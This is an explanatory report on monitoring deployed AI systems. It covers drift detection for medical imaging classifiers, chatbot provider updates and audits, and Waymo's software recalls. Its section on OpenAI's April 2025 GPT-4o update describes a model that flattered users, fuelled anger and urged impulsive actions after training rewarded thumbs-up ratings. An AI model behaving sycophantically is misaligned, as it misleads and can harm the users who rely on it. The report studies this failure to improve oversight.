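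In these tests, the classifier's scores alone were nearly as sensitive as the combined detector. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found that the scores' sensitivity depends on the kind of change. They tested scores with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and image features with MMD. The scores were better at detecting a change in how common a disease was, but poor at detecting changes unrelated to the diagnosis. On chest X-rays, they caught fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. On mammograms, with 250 examinations, they caught a quarter of the changes in scanner, while most of the feature tests caught at least 80%.

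The kind of change also determines the remedy. If a disease has only become more common, a hospital can often correct the model's probabilities with a simple adjustment, but the same adjustment can make them worse after a scanner change. To distinguish these cases, Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new prevalence from the model's scores, resample the old images to match it, and run the feature test again. If the difference disappears, they attribute the change to prevalence; if it remains, they conclude that the images themselves have changed.

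### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

The telephone helpline described earlier shows that an input alarm is not a reliable sign of harm. When the share of callers facing a long queue rose from 20% to 60%, the PSI for queue length would have been 0.72, nearly three times the level that indicates a substantial change, although the model's predictions were still right. When the recorded message made callers more patient, the PSI would have been zero, although the predictions for long queues were badly wrong.

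*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before vaccines existed and would greatly overestimate the risk once patients were vaccinated. If vaccination status is not an input and the patients otherwise look the same, monitoring the inputs would not reveal the problem.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, used a model with 48 inputs to choose chronic patients for nursing follow-up. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in one input, the latest result of a blood test for the enzyme LDH. Clalit then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the shift. *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which describes the case, notes that the shift could have affected the final score if it had occurred in a more important input. The alarm was still useful because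 the same fault could have harmed the predictions of another model that relied more on LDH.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, triggered alarms with changes they could prove were harmless. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers that each condense an image to 1,024 internal features and multiply them by a matrix to get 18 outputs. Some combinations of changes to the features cancel out in that multiplication. They made such changes at three strengths in each classifier, and no output moved by more than a ten-trillionth. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm all six times, while the same test on the outputs raised none.

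They also altered X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. To see which signals tracked real drops in performance, the researchers measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and the true labels. Shifts in the outputs predicted a worsening Brier score better than shifts in the features did, but the feature test was the best predictor of losses in AUC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error concerns it most before choosing a monitor. Both classifiers fell below the researchers' own quality threshold, but two better ones gave the same result for changes that left the outputs intact.

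Some input alarms do coincide with a drop in model performance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, monitored a model that uses health records, rather than images, to predict deaths among patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals. At one hospital, their detector picked up changes in how often staff ordered two blood tests. After each change, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but concluding that the model has become worse requires evidence about its errors.

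### Delay and false alarms

A detector needs enough images to distinguish real change from chance. Kore and colleagues tested this by adding male patients to the newer set. With 500 images per set, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once extra men made up 40% of the set. Trillium's data contained about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, but a hospital that takes 20 a day would need more than six months to collect as many. The pandemic triggered an alarm with only 500 images per set, which suggests that it changed the X-rays far more than adding men did.

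Short windows can reveal changes that long ones dilute. Subasri and colleagues detected no overall shift when they pooled the pandemic months. When they moved a 14-day window through the same records, they found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. But a short window contains fewer patients, so it misses smaller changes.

Frequent testing creates false alarms. A hospital that tests every day at the usual 5% level should expect alarms on about 18 days a year when nothing has changed. Testing many quantities creates even more. With 14 tests, one for each finding, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day could be as high as 51% if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction, which Roschewitz and colleagues use, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 14 would need a p-value below 0.36%. This controls false alarms within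 each round of testing, but not across a year of daily rounds. It also makes real changes harder to detect.

Control charts are designed for repeated checks. The simplest plots a number, such as the daily share of X-rays with a positive finding, against limits based on past variation. It responds quickly to a sudden jump but can miss a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations, so a lasting change eventually pushes the total past a limit. The total usually resets to zero whenever it falls below zero.

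Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied a version that adjusts for each patient's age and sex to two commercial chest X-ray products. For each finding, they estimated how likely the product was to flag a given patient, then looked for a doubling or halving of the odds. If a product normally flags 10% of patients of a given age and sex, a chart that looks for doubled odds adds 0.60 to its total for each flagged X-ray and subtracts 0.10 for each unflagged one. At the normal rate, the subtractions slightly outweigh the additions, so the total stays near zero. If the odds double, the product flags 18% and the total rises by about 0.03 per X-ray on average. With an alarm limit of 3, detection would take roughly 100 X-rays. Halving the limit would roughly halve the delay but produce more false alarms.

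Luis and colleagues set each limit by simulation so that a chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study period. They processed 898 past X-rays from one British hospital trust. Most findings remained stable, and the charts raised four alarms. The changes flagged included a rise in one product's reports of a mass in the centre of the chest and a fall in the other's reports of a calcified aorta. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance. A product with 20 findings needs 40 charts, which would raise two false alarms on average. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

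One of the simplest charts, the number of times an algorithm runs each week, may be the most useful. The Mayo Clinic uses control charts, two-sample tests and user feedback to monitor 17 imaging algorithms it developed, mainly for CT and MR scans rather than X-rays. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly runs dropped to zero for two of the algorithms. In one case, a change to the description attached to the scans had stopped the software from sending them to the algorithm. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often discovered such problems when results failed to appear.

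Another fault at Mayo took longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing, and the crashes seemed unrelated. The 2024 annual review, which had many more cases to compare, traced them to very large images and thin slices from a new type of CT scanner. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, and the median time to finish a case rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

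### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier's scores can also be used to estimate its accuracy. If the classifier is well calibrated, its average confidence should match the share of answers it gets right. Suppose it flags 200 of 1,000 X-rays with an average confidence of 80% and clears the other 800 with an average confidence of 95%. The estimate is then 160 correct flags, 40 false ones, 760 correct clearances and 40 missed cases. The hospital can calculate any of the usual measures from these four counts. For example, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, because the classifier flagged an estimated 160 of the 200 patients with the disease.

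Neural networks are often badly calibrated, so other methods start from the accuracy measured before release. Difference of confidences subtracts any later fall in average confidence from that accuracy. If a classifier was 90% accurate at validation and its average confidence has since fallen from 93% to 88%, its estimated accuracy is now 85%. For the same classifier, average threshold confidence sets a threshold at the confidence level that 90% of validation images exceed, matching the 90% accuracy. The share of live images above that threshold is the new accuracy estimate.

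Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, extended both methods by treating flagged and cleared images separately, which yields all four counts. They trained classifiers on each of three public chest X-ray collections and estimated how they would perform on the other two. On new images from the same collection, the accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 percentage points on average. On images from a different collection, the error was about 5 points, which is large enough to hide a serious decline. The extended threshold method did best overall. Estimates based on raw confidence were badly wrong about the share of flags that were correct.

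Flühmann and colleagues then tested the methods on two changes they controlled. First, they added white bars to the sides of some X-rays so that the classifier learned to associate the bars with disease. When they tested it on images where the association no longer held, its accuracy fell. The estimated accuracy also fell, but by less. Second, they changed the prevalence of disease, and all the methods gave poor estimates. Suppose that in the earlier example 5% of patients have the disease instead of 20%, while diseased and healthy lungs look the same as before. The classifier now flags about 40 diseased patients and 48 healthy ones, so only 46% of its flags are correct. If its average confidence in the flagged images remains near 80%, the estimate will too.

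A newer method, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation, recalibrates the model's confidence scores for the current inputs. Kivimäki (2025) explains in *Confidence-based monitoring* that the analyst trains a second classifier to distinguish old cases from live ones. The analyst then gives more weight to the old, labelled cases that most resemble live ones, and uses them to recalibrate the original model's confidence before averaging it. The method outperformed the alternatives on more than 900 combinations of models and US census datasets. It was designed for tabular data rather than images, and *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, which introduced it, covers only changes in the inputs.

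That restriction is common. Methods of this kind usually assume that there is no concept drift, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. When concept drift occurs, a model can be wrong more often without becoming less confident. Moving a model to another hospital can also change the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that the AUC of chest X-ray models fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on data from another source, and recommends checking calibration at each site.

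### Labelling a small random sample

A hospital can measure errors directly by having radiologists read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the AI's answers. If the classifier is about 90% accurate, 100 of these labels give an accuracy estimate with a margin of error of 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 384 labels reduce the margin to 3 points. Unlike a comparison of inputs, the labeled sample can reveal concept drift. The hospital can also apply the same statistical tests to the errors, an approach that *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends alongside tests for data drift.

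Random samples matter most when no radiologist routinely checks the AI's work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that, if an AI reported X-rays as normal on its own, radiologists read a random selection of them as an ongoing audit. Such an audit needs a large sample to detect rare errors. If the AI misses disease in 0.5% of the X-rays it calls normal, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no misses.

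Using radiologists' everyday reactions as labels takes less work but is less trustworthy. Luis and colleagues asked readers at two hospital trusts to accept or reject the AI's output over ten sessions. Acceptance stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, although neither product had changed. The readers whose acceptance rose may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. The researchers could not tell which because they had no independent labels.

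The labelled sample also has to match the current mix of patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. If the classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the sample gives an error rate of 9.2%. If women become 90% of patients and the hospital keeps labelling 90 men and 10 women, it will still measure 9.2%, although the true rate will have risen to 18.8%. An input alarm is valuable here, even though it doesn't measure errors, because it shows that the sample needs redrawing.

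Even a representative sample can hide harm to a small group. If accuracy falls from 92% to 72% for 5% of patients, overall accuracy drops by only one percentage point, and a sample of 384 would contain about 19 people from that group. A hospital can label extra images from small groups and weight the results to match each group's share of patients, but only for groups it can identify. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* warns that the characteristics defining a vulnerable group are often unmeasured or unknown, so a hospital's records may not show which patients belong to it.

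## Chatbots: when the provider's updates change behaviour for everyone

The main worry with the sepsis model and the X-ray classifiers was that patients would change while the software stayed the same. Chatbot providers change the software themselves, and a faulty update can reach every user within two days. Many questions people ask a chatbot also have no single correct answer, so a provider has to decide which qualities of an answer to test before it can notice that they have declined.

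### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI adjusts its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a set of prompts, several reward signals score each answer on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the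 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and users' ratings for the rest, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although the answers' scores on each signal have not changed.

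Before release, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal the update had trained the model to earn, so the test was a poor check on whether the model had become too eager to please.

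The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results, chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

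The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a provider adds to every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

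OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned a trial stage for volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this failure, but catching the next unforeseen one depends mainly on OpenAI keeping its promise to heed testers, which requires managers to accept a vague objection when the figures look good.

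### Worse answers without a new model

A provider can also make answers worse by accident, without changing the model's parameters. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining about poor responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline entirely to faults in the systems that run the models, and denies that the company ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

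| Fault | Started | Fixed on Anthropic's own service | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Rollout began 4 September, complete by 16 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray foreign characters and obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September | Some to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no share given |
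| The most likely next word sometimes dropped out | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share given |

The first fault grew after 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and its worst hour came two days later. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so the fault affected some people much more than others. For customers using the same model through Amazon's cloud service, the share sent to the wrong servers peaked at only 0.18%, and on Google's it was below 0.0004%.

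The third fault had a longer history. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and then picking one. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote this part of the software and, believing it had fixed the cause, removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The fault appeared only under certain conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

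Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, weeks after the first complaints. The company's quality tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

A test can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. As a rough illustration, suppose Claude answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, its average score drops by 0.24 percentage points, but a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2 points. If 16% are misrouted, the score drops by nearly 5 points, which the test could detect if someone ran it that day and sent the questions through the same servers as customers' requests.

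In response, Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and committed to running quality tests continuously on the servers customers use. OpenAI had tested the right model, but not for the behaviour that got worse. Anthropic's existing quality tests were too imprecise to show the damage. User complaints helped reveal both problems.

Fixes can also reach customers at different times. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, reported on 12 September that the company had acted on every cause and saw no ongoing issues. The fix for misrouted requests had fully reached Anthropic's and Google's services by 16 September, but was still being rolled out on Amazon's when the fuller account appeared.

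### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Complaints that a chatbot has become worse are hard to settle, as an early dispute over GPT-4 showed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide, reasoning step by step, whether a number was prime. In the study's first version, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported these figures to a wide audience.

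The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that every number in the test was prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, all the models were equally bad at the task and only their usual guess had changed.

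Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" nearly every time, which scores about 50% when half the numbers are composite. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. When the researchers asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored just 59.6%, so most of its advantage over the June version had come from writing out the steps.

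The choice of composites may explain the March version's score of 84%, which is hard to reconcile with pure guessing. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30. About two-thirds of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range are even or divisible by 5, and the March version could recognise such numbers. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it needed to get only about 70% of the random composites right to reach 84%. It could have done that by recognising the composites that are even or divisible by 5 and labelling almost everything else prime.

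Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. They say a model acquires its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, while later, cheaper fine-tuning, which providers repeat regularly, shapes its behaviour. A test with one fixed prompt measures behaviour, so a low score may mean only that the prompt no longer works.

The distinction may matter little to a business. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites another result from the 2023 study, in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the June version had begun to add ordinary text around its code, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. A product that ran the output directly would still have broken. *Test Before You Deploy* describes this as a drop without any version change,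 but the study compared two dated versions. OpenAI offered both through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

### How often hosted models change

Comparing two versions does not show changes made between releases. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models, at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent a single letter, "x", and asked for one token in reply, together with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, because the provider processes requests in batches and on different chips. The researchers therefore averaged them over several requests and used a random-reshuffling test, like the one used on the X-rays, to judge whether two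 periods differed.

At six of the ten providers, which together accounted for 147 of the endpoints, they found 36 likely changes over a combined 31 years of tracking, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 a year at one provider to 2.2 at another.

The method is cheap because each request is short. Running it every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for a 100-question algebra test. It was also slightly better than the algebra test at distinguishing 290 deliberately altered copies of five small models from the originals, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.88. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return the necessary probabilities. The method also cannot show whether a change came from the model or the hardware, or whether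 it made answers worse, so a detected change, like a drift alarm on X-rays, is a reason to run a proper quality test.

Some changes result from the provider's policy. Providers often offer an alias, a general model name that always points to the version they currently recommend. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced one alias, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in 19 months. A customer who used that alias throughout would have switched models repeatedly without changing any code.

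### What a business can do

*AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it occasionally fails to do so. The software reports no error, and the company discovers the problem weeks later, after customer satisfaction has started to fall.

The company's first defence is to pin the version, which means requesting a specific dated model instead of an alias. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine providers. All nine offered some kind of version name, but only five documented names that customers could pin, and only two listed the version each alias currently pointed to. One researcher scored the providers, and a co-author then checked the scores against the evidence.

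Pinning reduces unexpected changes but does not rule them out. A provider can alter safety filters, system prompts or hardware without changing the model's name, and Anthropic's faults affected customers who had changed nothing. Behaviour can also depend on the service that hosts the model. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they receive is the one described in its safety report. Such verification is technically possible for at least some models. The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can later confirm that it is identical.

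The second defence is a regression test, a fixed set of requests that the company reruns to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends treating a new model version like any other outside software component, with an automatic gate that blocks it until it meets set standards of safety and performance. A company using a pinned model can run the test before switching, but one using an alias has to run it on a schedule, because it may not know when the model has changed. If the company also wants to revise its own prompt, it should test the new model and the new prompt separately first, or it will not know which one caused a fault.

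*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of how much an update has changed a system's decisions:

D = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

Suppose the travel company keeps 500 typical requests and records whether the assistant answers, declines or passes the customer to a member of staff. If the update changes the outcome for 30 requests, D is 6%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so the company needs to look at all 30. It should also run the old version twice. If the outcome differs between those two runs for 4% of requests, much of the 6% may be ordinary variation. The fault with the flights would not count towards D, because the assistant still gives an answer. The company needs separate tests of the answers' content.

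Third, the company can sample live conversations. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that monitoring for software errors will not detect a silent model update, and recommends tracking answer length, similarity to earlier answers and customer satisfaction. Changes in these measures only suggest a problem, so someone also has to read a random sample of conversations. If the assistant normally puts non-stop flights first in 98% of relevant conversations, a weekly sample of 200 should contain about four failures. If an update cuts the rate to 90%, the sample should contain about 20, which is hard to miss. A weekly sample of 20 would contain about two failures after the update, but two or more would also occur by chance in 6% of weeks without any update.

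Pinning a version only postpones a change, because providers eventually withdraw old versions. The withdrawal date can differ between services. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until 10 September. A company should record the date that applies to its own supplier and leave enough time to test a replacement and revise its prompts. Once the old version is gone, the company can no longer compare the two or switch back.

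### Where fixed tests and AI graders fall short

A fixed test set covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, as OpenAI found with sycophancy. It also becomes less representative as customers start asking about other things. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on both the fixed set, to check that familiar tasks still work, and a newly collected set of requests, to see how the system handles current demand.

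Test results can also improve without the product improving. A company that keeps rewording its prompt until all 500 stored requests pass may have fitted the prompt to those requests. Providers could do the same on a larger scale if regulators judged them by a public test. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a provider might optimise for the official questions while its model's behaviour changed elsewhere. Rotating the questions, or letting qualified outsiders test the model with private ones, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

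Reading hundreds of answers takes time, so a company may have another language model grade them. The grader's mistakes can hide part of a decline in quality. Suppose it approves 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If the share of good answers falls from 90% to 80%, the approval rate falls only from 87.5% to 80%, so the measured decline is a quarter smaller than the actual one. The grader may also share a weakness with the model it grades. One trained on human ratings could favour flattering answers, much as users did in OpenAI's trial.

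If the grader is also a hosted model, its provider may update it too, so a change in scores could come from either model. To find out which, the company can keep a set of old answers that people have graded and have the grader score them again from time to time. If those scores shift by more than their usual variation, the grader has changed, because the answers are the same. Comparing the scores with the human grades also shows whether the change made the grader more accurate.

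### Matching checks to the speed of change

A business can test the model it receives, but it cannot see how the provider trains that model or decides to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine the developers of the most capable models. Because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, the paper also proposes that auditors check each element about as often as it changes.

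| What auditors examine | When |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, procedures for releases and incidents | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, new releases, later adjustments to a model, serious incidents | Each time one occurs |
| The behaviour of the live service, its configuration, patterns of use | Continuously, by automated monitoring |

Under this scheme, the GPT-4o update would have prompted a review because it was a new release. Auditors could have asked why OpenAI had overridden its expert testers. The routine traffic change that worsened Anthropic's first fault would probably not have prompted a review, so detecting its effect would have depended on continuous monitoring.

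Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to list the conditions they rest on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed it. They compare this with aviation, where an organisation has to apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

They acknowledge that developers may update AI systems far more often than manufacturers change other regulated products, and that the effects can be subtle or gradual. There is also no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new certification. Auditors would spend their time on harmless updates if the threshold were too low, but a threshold set too high could leave a certificate valid for a system that behaves quite differently from the one certified.

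Abraham and Bucknall propose that the response depend on the kind of change, with a full re-evaluation when a model gains a dangerous ability or its refusals change significantly, updated documentation when its behaviour drifts past a set limit, and a logged disclosure when the provider alters a component such as a filter or system prompt. The numerical limits they give are only illustrative. They found that six of the nine providers had contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, which could deter outsiders from checking whether a limit had been crossed.

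Cost and access are further obstacles. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and would still rely heavily on the company's own statements. The continuous monitoring they want for high assurance would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought such monitoring might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon.

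A review from October 2026 shows how limited outside checks can still be. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through unintended behaviour. However, they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

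## Driverless cars: what a fleet's safety record says about its newest software

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can replace its whole fleet's software in about two weeks. A US vehicle maker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report, whereas a chatbot's users may never learn that its provider has changed it. Since late 2025 Waymo has reported that its cars drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. It knew of no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the freeway incidents of autumn 2026, so its crash statistics, which compare well with those of human drivers, could not have revealed either problem.

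### How a fault with school buses reached the road

Waymo releases driving software at regular intervals, installs it in stages and monitors the cars for problems. Its Field Safety Committee can order an urgent correction or restrict where the cars drive, and its Safety Board decides on recalls. Waymo owns every car, so a recall usually means a software update rather than a trip to a garage.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school-bus fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and this feature did not cause the fault until the release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove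 on while the red lights were still flashing.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. The same month, an Atlanta television station aired a video of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. During October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and it updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The full correction took eight weeks from the first known case, and the cars received 12 police citations in that time.

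The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of them happened after Waymo reassured the district about software updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain a further incident on 1 December, described in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo declined. On 2 December the Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

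The violations continued, and the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished the update.

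That does not prove the update failed, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before an update and 30 in the ten months after it. Most would have followed the update, even though the monthly rate fell from ten to three. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny. This is weak evidence too, since schools close for the summer and police do not see every violation. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove on too soon.

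### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway problem seems to have been a long-standing weakness rather than a fault in one new release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on construction zones, gives production dates from March 2022 to May 2026, whereas the school-bus recall covered software from an 11-week period. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

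| 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracks and responds to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | New restrictions the next day, a software update from 16 June, freeway driving again from 25 June |
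| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | A software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | A California ban on 11 November, a national halt to freeway rides, a new recall on 19 November |

The June update was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It did not prevent the autumn incidents, and it is unclear whether it made such incidents rarer, because the published counts omit the closures the cars handled correctly. The 6 November update aimed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three cars entered such lanes three days later.

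Waymo also responded differently the second time. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents, and it told Quartz (2026) that it had done so voluntarily and had notified regulators. In the autumn it was still driving on freeways after eight incidents in five weeks, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned it from them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV pointed to three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November and a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic the next day, video of which had spread widely. The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

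The ban applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo was still keeping its driverless service off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

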